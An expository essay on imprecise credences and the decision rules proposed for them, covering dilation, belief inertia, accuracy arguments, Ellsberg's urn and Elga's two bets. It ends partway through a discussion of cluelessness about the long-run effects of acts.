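# Imprecise credences, cluelessness and choices about the long-run future

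## What are imprecise credences, and does evidence ever call for them?

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true. Bayesian philosophers and statisticians usually take a rational person's credences to be sharp, or precise, meaning that they are single numbers between 0 and 1 that together obey the laws of probability. An imprecise credence is a range or set of numbers. Defenders of imprecise credences think that some evidence is too thin or too mixed to support any one number, and that a rational person's confidence should reflect this. The question matters in practice because nearly all evidence about the distant effects of present acts is thin and mixed.

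Everyone in the debate agrees that if a coin is known to be fair, credence in heads should be 1/2, matching the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a harder example, the claim that by 2080 the Earth's surface will have warmed by over four degrees on average. It is hard to justify a credence of 0.75 in this claim rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. A credence of exactly 0.75 treats the warming as just as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and any other credence treats it as more or less likely than that. Few people could say which is right, and it is not obvious that thinking harder would help.

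### How the model works

The usual model replaces a person's single probability function with a set of them, C. Bas van Fraassen named this set the representor, and other writers call it a credal set. The person's credence in a claim X is then the collection of values c(X) that the functions c in C assign to X. The bottom of that collection is the lower probability of X and the top is its upper probability. The lower probability of X and the upper probability of not-X sum to 1, so if the lower probability of rain is 0.3, the upper probability of no rain is 0.7.

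The values in an imprecise credence need not fill an interval. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, imagine a coin found across the street from a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. A credence in heads of {1/4, 3/4} fits that evidence better than the whole interval from 1/4 to 3/4, because the factory makes no coins with a bias in between.

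When the person learns E, each function in the set moves to its own conditional probabilities, c(X | E), and any function that gave E probability zero drops out. Suppose someone's functions range from 0.2 to 0.8 on whether the coin from the factory is the heads-heavy kind, and it then lands heads once. Heads is three times as likely from a heads-heavy coin, so a function that began at 0.2 moves to about 0.43 and one that began at 0.8 moves to about 0.92, which shifts the range upwards and narrows it a little.

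The set also contains information that the ranges leave out. If someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, her credences in heads and in tails may each range from 0 to 1. But the two credences add up to 1 in every function in her set, which the ranges alone don't show.

John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. In 1974, Isaac Levi gave this idea its modern form by using sets of probability functions. He distinguished beliefs that a person cannot fully report from beliefs that are themselves unsettled, however well she knows her own mind. He called the second kind "indeterminate", and this is what most philosophers now mean by an imprecise credence. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) started from the prices at which a person would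 trade gambles. Bruno de Finetti had assumed that she has one fair price for each gamble, at which she would either buy or sell. Walley dropped this assumption, as C. A. B. Smith had before him. Her lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price she would pay for it, and her upper prevision is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Between the two, she may decline to trade. For a gamble that pays 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise, these prices are the lower and upper probabilities of X. The envelope theorem, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, connects Walley's prices to Levi's sets by showing that her buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values across some set of probability functions.

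Dempster–Shafer belief functions measure support for a claim without requiring the support for X and for not-X to add up to 1. They are a special case of lower probabilities, since each is the lower probability of some set of probability functions, but many sets have lower probabilities that are not belief functions.

### The case from evidence

In 2005, the philosopher James Joyce distinguished the balance of evidence (how far it favours X over not-X) from its weight (how much of it there is) and its specificity (how narrowly it fixes the probability of X). Someone who has watched a hundred coin tosses, half of them heads, has evenly balanced and fairly weighty evidence, while someone who has seen no tosses has no evidence on either side. Assigning both people a credence of 1/2 in heads doesn't capture this difference.

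Joyce's strongest demand concerns specificity. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) calls the test case Mystery Coin. The only evidence is that the chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce thinks that a credence of 0.5 here is irrational, because anyone who holds it behaves as though the evidence excluded every other chance, which it does not. On his view, a rational person's representor should therefore contain, for every number from 0.05 to 0.95, a credence function that assigns that number to heads.

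Levi objected that on some evidence a numerically determinate judgement would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Elga quotes this passage in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and disagrees, because of an argument about bets, but he also gives an example that illustrates the objection. A stranger pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and an onlooker has to judge how likely it is that toothpaste comes next. With an unfamiliar coin, symmetry is at least some reason to choose 1/2, but the onlooker has no such reason to choose any particular number.

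A rule of indifference spreads credence evenly over the open possibilities, but the number it gives depends on how one describes them. Suppose we know only that an ice crystal takes between one and two hours to fall through a cloud. If we spread credence evenly over the time, the probability that it takes less than ninety minutes is 1/2. But we know equally little about its speed, which lies between half a cloud-depth and one cloud-depth an hour. If we spread credence evenly over the speed, the probability of the same event is 2/3. A set of probability functions can include both answers, whereas a sharp Bayesian has to prefer one description.

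Sharp Bayesians have a better answer about weight, because a single probability function can represent the difference between heavy and light evidence. Brian Skyrms's notion of resilience measures weight by how much a credence would change in response to more evidence. A Bayesian who starts with her credence spread evenly over an unfamiliar coin's possible biases has a credence of 1/2 in heads, and a single head raises it to 2/3. After a hundred tosses, fifty of them heads, her credence is 1/2 again, but one more head raises it only to about 0.505.

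This seems right but incomplete. It does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer a single bet on the fair coin to the same bet on the unfamiliar one, since both have the same expected value. A theory that favored bets on more resilient credences would depart from orthodox Bayesianism as much as sets do. The reply also does not address the problem of arbitrariness, because no evidence supported choosing an even spread over biases.

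The charge of arbitrariness also applies to imprecise credences. Mahtani, in a survey chapter, gives the example of a credence that runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Why not from 0.11 to 0.39? If weak evidence cannot fix one number, it can hardly fix two, and using a set of sets would only raise the same problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pragmatic reply, which is that a representor is a model of a state of belief, and a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. That reply is fair if the aim is to describe beliefs, but it is less convincing for anyone who says, with Joyce, that evidence dictates the set. Still, an arbitrary endpoint matters less than an arbitrary sharp credence, because it affects only the judgements near it, while the sharp credence settles every comparison the person could make.

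The width of the range also doesn't measure the weight of the evidence, and it tracks the evidence's specificity only roughly. Two equally reliable witnesses, one testifying that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails, provide more evidence than no testimony would, but they may still leave the range wide.

### Dilation

In Roger White's 2010 coin puzzle, imprecision spreads to a credence that seems like it should be precise. Mark knows nothing about a claim p, but Jack knows whether it is true. Jack takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "p" and "not-p" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the coin so that Mark cannot tell heads from tails. Mark watches him toss it, and it lands with "p" showing. How confident should Mark now be that it landed heads?

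Let x be the probability that some function in Mark's representor gives to p. There are two ways for "p" to show. The coin can land heads while p is true, with probability ½x, or land tails while p is false, with probability ½(1 − x). These add up to ½. Therefore

c(heads | "p" shows) = ½x ÷ ½ = x.

If "not-p" shows instead, the same steps give 1 − x. Now suppose Mark's credence in p runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the toss, every credence function in his set assigns exactly 1/2 to heads. After the toss, his credence in heads widens to run from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever side he sees, and this widening is called dilation.

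White objects that seeing a word whose truth Mark cannot judge seems irrelevant to how the coin fell. His second objection is that Mark knows in advance that his credence in heads will run from 0.1 to 0.9. According to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person's present credence should match what she expects her later credence to be, so it seems Mark should already have this imprecise credence, even though he knows the coin is fair.

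The reply about relevance is convincing. For someone certain of p, seeing "p" would prove that the coin landed heads. A sharp Bayesian whose credence in p is 0.7 must raise their credence in heads to 0.7 on seeing "p". Seeing "p" is irrelevant to heads only if the credence in p is exactly 1/2, and Mark has no grounds for singling out that value. Sharp Bayesians who disagree about p would all start with credence 1/2 in heads and reach different credences once the coin lands, without any of them making a mistake.

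Each function in the set satisfies Reflection. A function with x = 0.9 assigns equal probability to ending at 0.9 and at 0.1, and the average is 1/2. The two possible later states have the same range for heads, but they are different sets, because a function that ends high if "p" shows ends low if "not-p" shows. Reflection appears to be violated only if we treat the range as the whole of Mark's belief. White's critics have the stronger argument if Reflection applies to each function separately, but a reader who thinks it governs the overall state will reject that condition.

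Dilation still has a drawback. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone with sharp credences who maximises expected value, free information is never expected to do harm. Dilation weakens that guarantee. Under some decision rules, Mark would rather bet on heads without looking at the coin. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that only part of Good's result still holds.

### Belief inertia

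A different worry is that no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow the widest sets of credences. Suppose two hypotheses exhaust the possibilities, and a representor includes every prior credence in the first one, from 0 to 1. Then evidence arrives that is a thousand times likelier if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Most of the functions move close to 1, but one that began at about one in a hundred thousand ends at only 0.01, and others began lower still. For any credence from 0 to 1, some function in the set ends there, so the range after learning is still 0 to 1.

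Walley was unmoved by this. Complete ignorance is a trivial state, he thought, and nobody should expect it to be useful, whereas priors that are merely close to it can learn perfectly well. His model for repeated trials shows how. Treat each prior about a coin as if it were worth a fixed number of imaginary tosses, and fix that number, the prior's strength, at 2. Let the share of heads among the imaginary tosses be any t between 0 and 1. After 8 heads in 10 real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

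(8 + 2t) ÷ (10 + 2),

which runs from 8/12 to 10/12. Before any tosses the same formula gives t, so the range for the next toss was as wide as it could be. After 80 heads in 100 tosses it runs from about 0.78 to 0.80. Learning is possible because the set leaves out stubborn priors, those that would need thousands of tosses to budge.

With a strength of 1 instead of 2, the same ten tosses would give a range of 8/11 to 9/11. The evidence doesn't determine which strength to use, so the modeller has to choose. Susanna Rinard takes a similar approach, arguing that a maximally wide prior is never a legitimate state of belief, and another proposal would discard functions that gave very low probability to what then happened. All these solutions add something to the rule of keeping every function that the evidence allows.

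Joyce's demand in Mystery Coin leads directly to this problem. The chance of heads cannot be below 0.05, so a function that gives heads exactly 0.05 must assign probability 1 to the chance being 0.05, and no run of heads will change that. The function that gives heads 0.95 is fixed in the same way. A representor that contains both will still range from 0.05 to 0.95 after a million tosses. Inertia is therefore a weak objection to imprecise credences in general, but a strong one to the view that unspecific evidence alone determines which functions belong in the set.

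### Accuracy

The last objection assumes that credences should be accurate. A scoring rule assigns a penalty according to how far a credence is from the truth. The best known, the Brier score, gives a credence c a penalty of (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. It is strictly proper, which means that a person with a sharp credence expects a lower penalty from reporting that credence than from reporting any other.

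Nothing quite like it exists for ranges. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no continuous scoring rule that outputs a single number is strictly proper for interval forecasts. In one of their examples, the penalty for an interval is the squared error of its more favourable end, which is the upper probability if the event happens and the lower if it does not. The interval from 0 to 1 then never receives a penalty, so everyone should report total ignorance. Adding the interval's width to the penalty prevents this, but the penalty is then 9/16 for the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 and only 1/4 for a flat 0.5, whether or not the event happens. Someone whose honest credence is that interval therefore does better by reporting 0.5.

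They also found a way around this problem, which is to score each end of the interval separately and use the second score only to break ties in the first. Honest reporting is then uniquely best under certain rules for choosing with imprecise credences. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) takes another approach, in which the decision maker who will use the forecast first tells the forecaster how she wants indecision resolved. Both approaches help elicit honest reports, but they don't settle whether an imprecise credence can be more accurate than a sharp one.

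Schoenfield argues that it cannot, at least in the cases that matter. Suppose that accuracy is a number and that it varies continuously across sharp credences. Suppose also that no coherent state, sharp or imprecise, is dominated, meaning that no rival is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. Take any imprecise credence about a coin, and let r be its accuracy if the coin lands heads. Sharp credences cover every level of accuracy from worst to best, so one of them also has accuracy r if the coin lands heads. The two must also be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, because otherwise one would dominate the other.

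Defenders of imprecision may object that an imprecise state should get an imprecise score. Schoenfield answers with a further proof that allows scores to be sets, or anything else, provided that accuracy depends only on the credences and on which claims are true. An interval centred on 0.5 gets the same score whether the outcome is heads or tails, and so does a sharp 0.5. If the interval were more accurate than 0.5 in one case, it would be more accurate in both, and 0.5 would be dominated. Hence the interval is never more accurate than 0.5. Schoenfield then adds a principle she calls Permission: if, on every acceptable measure, some alternative is never less accurate than a given state, rationality cannot require that state. So rationality does not require an imprecise credence in Mystery Coin.

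The same argument also works in reverse, so it may prove too much. The interval is never less accurate than 0.5, so by Permission nobody would have to hold 0.5, even about a coin known to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who ground all rationality in accuracy, and who want credences to match known chances, should not even permit the imprecise states. But when scores are not numbers, "never less accurate" may mean only that the two states are incomparable, and a defender of imprecision can reasonably doubt that Permission holds in such cases.

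Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised the impossibility result to cover Dempster–Shafer functions over finitely many possibilities as well, and asked which of its assumptions to give up. Abandoning continuity is hopeless, because the measure of accuracy would have to jump almost everywhere. Joyce would deny that the inaccuracy of an imprecise state is one number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to require only that a rational person regard her own credence as rational, not as the only rational one. Even then, any measure that meets their other conditions gives each imprecise credence the same score as some sharp credence within its range. They agree with Schoenfield that accuracy alone gives no reason to be imprecise.

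They do not think this matters much, and their reason is the best answer to the objection. The case for imprecision was always about the quality of evidence. Suppose that Alison, a historian, knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs are equally accurate, but only hers rests on good evidence. If evidence can affect which of two equally accurate beliefs is rational, it can also decide between a credence of 0.5 and a range when the two are equally accurate.

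Joyce cannot easily use this answer, because he holds that rules of evidence "have no independent normative status" and exist to serve accuracy. But a defender of imprecise credences who thinks that fitting one's evidence matters in its own right can accept all these theorems and still hold that some evidence requires imprecise credences.

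## How should someone with imprecise credences choose?

A person with sharp credences can follow the standard rule of decision theory, which is to maximise expected value. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Someone with imprecise credences often has no single expected value for each act. Suppose that her credence in a claim H runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Option A yields 10 units of value if H is true and 0 otherwise, and option B yields 0 if H is true and 10 otherwise. Under the function in her representor that gives H a probability of 0.3, A has an expected value of 3 and B has an expected value of 7. Under the function that gives H a probability of 0.7, these values are reversed.

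A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. To see why they are not equal, let D be an option that pays 1 less than A in every case. If A and B were equally good, D would be worse than B, but D has an expected value of 6 and B only 3 under the function that gives H a probability of 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts incomparability as a merit of imprecise credences, since people really are undecided between some options and adding a small bonus to one doesn't settle the matter, but an undecided person still has to choose.

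### Four rules

The table applies four rules to these three options and to C, which pays 4 for sure. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares all four rules.

| Option | Pays if H | Pays if not H | Expected value | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 to 7 | allowed | allowed | allowed | no |
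| B | 0 | 10 | 3 to 7 | allowed | allowed | allowed | no |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | no | allowed | allowed | chosen |
| D | 9 | −1 | 2 to 6 | no | no | allowed | no |

E-admissibility, which Levi defended, permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the representor. A has the highest expected value on functions that give H a probability above 0.5, and B has the highest on functions that give it less. The better of the two always has an expected value of at least 5, so C never has the highest.

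Maximality, which Walley favoured, permits an act unless some other single act has higher expected value on every probability function. C is permitted because A is worth only 3 on some functions and B only 3 on others. D is not permitted because A is worth 1 more than D on every function.

Interval dominance excludes an act only if its highest expected value is below another act's lowest. D's highest expected value is 6, which is above every other act's lowest, so D is not excluded even though A does better whatever happens. The rule compares only the ranges, not how the values of A and D rise and fall together. Troffaes prevents this result by first discarding any act that another beats in every case, but the rule still tends to leave too many acts.

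Γ-maximin picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that is C, whose lowest expected value is 4, compared with 3 for A and B and 2 for D. The rule nearly always gives an answer, but it evaluates each act as if the least favourable function in the set were correct. Someone who follows it would take a sure 3.01 over A, even though A's expected value might be as high as 7.

Every E-admissible act is maximal, and every maximal act is permitted under interval dominance. Under these three rules, removing functions from the representor can remove permitted acts but never add any. Under Γ-maximin, it can add them. If new evidence narrowed the credence in H to between 0.6 and 0.7, A's lowest value would rise to 6, and Γ-maximin would permit A instead of C.

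The main difference between E-admissibility and maximality is that only maximality permits C. Calling C permissible seems odd, because every function in the set ranks some other act above it. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends maximality on the ground that a preference between two acts should not depend on which other acts are available. E-admissibility permits C when A or B is the only alternative, but forbids it when both are available.

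The disagreement disappears if she can toss a fair coin to decide between A and B. When H has probability p, the toss is worth

½ × 10p + ½ × 10(1 − p) = 5.

The coin toss has the same expected value on every function and beats C on each of them, so maximality no longer permits C. More generally, when a person can randomise freely over a finite list of options, the two rules permit the same acts, provided that her representor is closed and includes every weighted average of its members. Γ-maximin also recommends the toss, but someone who follows it may not stick with the result. Once the coin has selected A, A's lowest expected value is 3 again, and she will want to switch to C if it is still available.

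### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a common pattern of choices that no sharp credences can explain. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. Then they choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many choose the bets with known chances, which are red in the first case and black or yellow in the second.

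Let b be the probability of black. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers betting on red to betting on black must think b is below 1/3. Preferring a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow requires b to be above 1/3, because the first bet wins with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1 − b.

Γ-maximin explains the common pattern of choices because it requires choosing the bet with the higher minimum expected value. If b runs from 0 to 2/3, the minimum is $33.33 for the bet on red and $0 for the bet on black. In the second pair, it is $66.67 for black or yellow and $33.33 for red or yellow.

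Economists know this rule as maxmin expected utility. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it in 1989 from weaker versions of the axioms behind ordinary expected utility. One of their axioms is that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the table, for example, Γ-maximin values A and B at 3 each and the coin toss between them at 5. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if she were maximising her lowest expected value over some set of probability functions. The set is inferred from her choices, so the theorem doesn't show that her evidence supports it, or that she ought to be so cautious.

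Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism applies worst-case reasoning over sets of probability distributions to learning agents whose hypotheses may not describe their environment exactly. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of the payoff it expected from them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. They found that, in the worst case, it came closer to the best strategy's performance than classical agents did.

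Maximality permits the common choices in Ellsberg's problem, because neither option in either pair is better on every function, but it also permits the opposite choices. E-admissibility permits each choice on its own too, since it agrees with maximality whenever there are only two options. The rules differ over whether someone may adopt both choices as a policy. Choosing red and then black or yellow is worth $100 in total, whatever b is. If b is above 1/3, it would be better to choose black the first time, and if b is below 1/3, it would be better to choose red or yellow the second time. The common policy is therefore not uniquely best on any function, but no single alternative is better on every function. Mogensen takes this to favour maximality.

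All the policies tie on the function that sets b at exactly 1/3, so E-admissibility does allow the common one. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, replies that people who dislike unknown chances would still choose red if the bet on black paid slightly more, and this bonus breaks the tie. But the bonus also causes trouble for maximality, because choosing black and then red or yellow would now be worth slightly more than $100 on every function that gives black any chance. The urn example therefore favours maximality over E-admissibility less clearly than Mogensen suggests.

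The common choices could also be a mistake. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people carry over a habit that serves them well elsewhere, suspecting that anyone offering a bet can influence the odds. Some experiments have found these choices less often than the literature usually assumes.

### Elga's two bets

Elga uses a sequence of choices to argue that no rule for imprecise credences is acceptable. Suppose someone's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. A bookmaker offers her a bet on which she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Immediately afterwards, he offers her a second bet, on which she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, she cares only about money, and she learns nothing about H between the offers.

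If H has probability p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p, which runs from −5 to 12.5 across her representor. The second is worth 25p − 10, which runs from −7.5 to 10. E-admissibility and maximality both allow her to refuse either bet when it is considered alone. But taking both would give her a sure $5, while refusing both would give her nothing. Nobody with a sharp credence would refuse both, because refusing the first makes sense only if p is at least 0.6 and refusing the second only if p is at most 0.4.

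One way to prevent this is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to her, but if her evidence is too thin to support a precise credence, it is hard to see how it could support a precise price. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) includes a further criticism from Sarah Moss, that the midpoint rule can produce a pattern of bets that no sharp credences would justify. The rule therefore doesn't even secure the consistency that was supposed to be its advantage.

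On another proposal, refusing the first bet removes from her representor every function that gives that bet positive expected value. She is then at least 0.6 confident in H and accepts the second bet. Elga objects that this changes her beliefs without any evidence. On the same reasoning, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain just by deciding to wear a rain poncho.

Judging whole plans or sequences of choices is more promising. No function ranks refusing both bets highest, so a person who has refused the first would have to accept the second. Elga compares two situations. In one, Sally has refused the first bet and now considers the second. In the other, nobody ever offered her the first bet. The second bet has the same consequences in both situations and her beliefs are the same, so Elga thinks the same choices must be rational in both. A defender of plans can answer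 that this assumes only future consequences matter, which is the point in dispute. Even so, it is a real drawback that Sally has to let a past refusal decide her choice when it affects nothing she cares about.

### Looking ahead

Γ-maximin avoids Elga's result without binding the bettor to a plan. She reasons by backward induction, starting with her second choice. If she has accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it has a lowest expected value of −$5, so she accepts. If she has refused the first bet, accepting the second has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves her with nothing, so she refuses. Her first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, and she accepts both bets. Elga originally claimed that Γ-maximin could lead her to refuse both, but he conceded in his errata that it does not.

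In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that the solution also works for other ranges of credence. His proof assumes the bettor is certain that she will choose rationally, remember her first choice and keep the same credence in H. If her lowest credence in H is above 0.4, she would accept the second bet even after refusing the first. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing the first bet has a lowest expected value of at most $0, while accepting it has a lowest expected value of at least $5. These assumptions do not solve the problem for E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance, because those rules can leave her second choice open, so she cannot work out what she will do.

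In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) doubts that people with imprecise credences can predict their choices in this way. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain on a distant date might pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does, but might just as easily decline. Similarly, once someone has refused the first of Elga's bets, accepting the second amounts to paying 40 cents for each dollar she would receive if H is true. That price is well within her range, so her choice may depend on a whim. This is a good objection to using Γ-maximin to describe how ordinary people avoid refusing both bets. It is weaker against someone who has adopted Γ-maximin, since she can use the rule to predict her choice.

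More seriously, Γ-maximin can require a person to pay to avoid free information. Looking at the painted coin widens Mark's credence in heads to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever word he sees. Suppose he can have either $4 for sure or a bet that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Without looking, he values the bet at $5 and takes it. If he looks, the bet's lowest expected value falls to $1, so he takes the $4. Since he can foresee this, he would pay up to $1 not to look. He could look safely if he could stick to his original plan, but Elga rejects relying on past plans in this way. According to Mogensen, maximality sometimes permits people to pay to avoid information in such cases, but does not require it.

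In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) looks for a rule that solves Elga's problem and still leaves most choices open. His rule requires a person's next act to begin some sequence that is best on at least one of her credence functions. She must also avoid any act that her later permissible choices could turn into a bad sequence, if another act carries no such risk. In Elga's case, she has to accept the first bet, because the result will then be acceptable whatever she does about the second. When the second bet is offered, she can ignore the past, as Elga demands.

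Sud then shows that his own rule fails in a slightly more complicated case. Michael knows nothing about a claim q, so his credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. He opens one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. Each pair in the table gives the payoff in dollars if q is true, followed by the payoff if q is false.

| | Door 4 (4 / −4) | Door 5 (−4 / 4) | Door 6 (2 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9 / 5) | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
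| Door 2 (5 / 10) | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 (8 / 7) | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

When Michael reaches the second stage, each of Doors 4, 5 and 6 is best on at least one of his credence functions, so he may open any of them. But whether or not q is true, opening Door 1 or Door 3 and then Door 5 is worse than opening Door 2 and then Door 6, and opening Door 2 and then Door 4 is worse than opening Door 1 and then Door 6. So whichever door he opens first, he may then complete a sequence that he could have seen was inferior. Γ-maximin avoids this problem because it requires him to open Door 3 and then Door 6, which guarantees at least $9.

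In a simpler example, which Sud credits to Seamus Bradley, a person faces two incomparable bets. She must add a small bonus to one of them and then choose between them. Whichever bet she improves, she may later choose the other, even though she could have added the bonus to that bet and chosen it.

Bradley also finds a conflict between passing Elga's test and allowing Ellsberg's choices. To solve Elga's problem, Moss proposes that a person usually identifies with one function in her representor for the length of a sequence, and Susanna Rinard proposes that a sequence is definitely impermissible if every function forbids it. Like Sud's rule, both proposals require a single function to support the whole sequence, which prevents someone from refusing both of Elga's bets. But no single function supports Ellsberg's choices, except the one on which everything ties, even if the two bets concern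 separate draws from the urn. Γ-maximin passes Elga's test and allows Ellsberg's choices, but Bradley considers it too precise, because it ranks almost every pair of options and so removes the indecision that imprecise credences are supposed to represent.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong. In their view, a rule is defective if it requires someone to accept a sure loss, but not if it only permits a series of choices that leads to one. Elga claims that refusing both bets is irrational, but admits that he can support this only by asking readers to imagine the case vividly. His claim is still hard to give up when the bettor knows exactly which bets she will be offered and cares only about money. A rule that permits her to refuse both needs to be supplemented, even if it is right about each bet taken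 separately.

The lack of a good decision rule does not by itself show that credences should be sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that incomparable goods create the same difficulties over sequences of choices, and few people would infer that all goods must be comparable. Sharp credences do not easily explain Elga's case either. Mahtani observes that sensible people waver over many bets. If someone with sharp credences can waver, they could still refuse both bets. If they can't, nearly everyone is irrational about ordinary matters, such as whether it will rain on a distant date.

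## Does ignorance of long-run effects leave us unable to say which acts do most good?

Elga's bets and Ellsberg's urn involve a few dollars and a single uncertain claim. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible faces far more uncertainty, because the effects of an act continue long after anyone can trace them. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that this uncertainty is a decisive objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Later writers reformulated his argument using imprecise credences, and their versions are a problem for anyone who gives weight to consequences, consequentialist or not.

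### Small acts and who is born

Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Had he killed her, Hitler would never have existed. Shiller notes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive. Most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants were therefore, like Angie, his ancestors.

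Trivial acts change who is born later, just as killings and rescues do. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves describes someone who helps an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The act is then partly responsible for everything this child does that the other child would not have done, and for the consequences. Most such differences matter more than one person's safe crossing.

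Lenman concludes that the foreseeable effects of most acts are a tiny part of their total effects, and that we cannot tell whether the rest are good or bad. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out how this is supposed to refute consequentialism. If consequentialism were true, we could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since that act also changed who was born. But we can tell that he did, so the argument concludes that consequentialism is false.

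An act can change who is born, and such changes multiply from one generation to the next, so its effects do not die away like ripples on a pond, as G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart had hoped they would. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue against expecting the good and bad effects to roughly balance. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects the total is on average about 80 units from zero, and with a million it is about 800.

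Shiller defends a version of the ripples idea that relies on chance. If the laws of nature leave many events to chance, then Richard's choice to spare Angie left an enormous number of futures open, and killing her would have left open another enormous number. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck does not change its chance of coming up after a fair shuffle, and Shiller thinks centuries of chance events shuffle the effects of ordinary acts in the same way. Sparing Angie made Hitler's birth possible, but perhaps it did not change the probability that someone just like him would be born.

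This argument requires a great deal of objective chance in the world. It also assumes that the futures an act leaves open resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before. The second assumption is reasonable for a kind act in the street, but less so for an act that pushes the future in a particular direction, and the later arguments concern such acts.

### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

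Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will actually turn out better. For any two acts, she thinks, our credence that one of them will have the better outcome should stay close to 1/2. But we can still compare their expected values. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly matching story in which failing to help her does. If each story has probability q and the dictator would do an amount of harm h, the two stories contribute

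−qh + qh = 0

to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Only the foreseeable benefit is left, and it keeps its full weight. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

Lenman objects that the equal probabilities come from a principle of indifference, and such principles give contradictory answers when one redescribes the possibilities, as with the falling ice crystal. Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only an unrestricted principle. Medical statisticians commonly start from a "flat" prior, and a person who refused all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for believing a doctor about a test result. Nobody has worked out exactly when indifference is legitimate, but Greaves's reply succeeds on this point because the paired stories about the old woman differ only in which act they begin with, and it is hard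 to think of a redescription that would favour one over the other.

It succeeds only where the possibilities match, however. Greaves describes another kind of case, complex cluelessness, which meets three conditions:

1. There is some reason to expect act A's unforeseeable effects to be systematically and substantially better than act B's.
2. There is also some reason to expect the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

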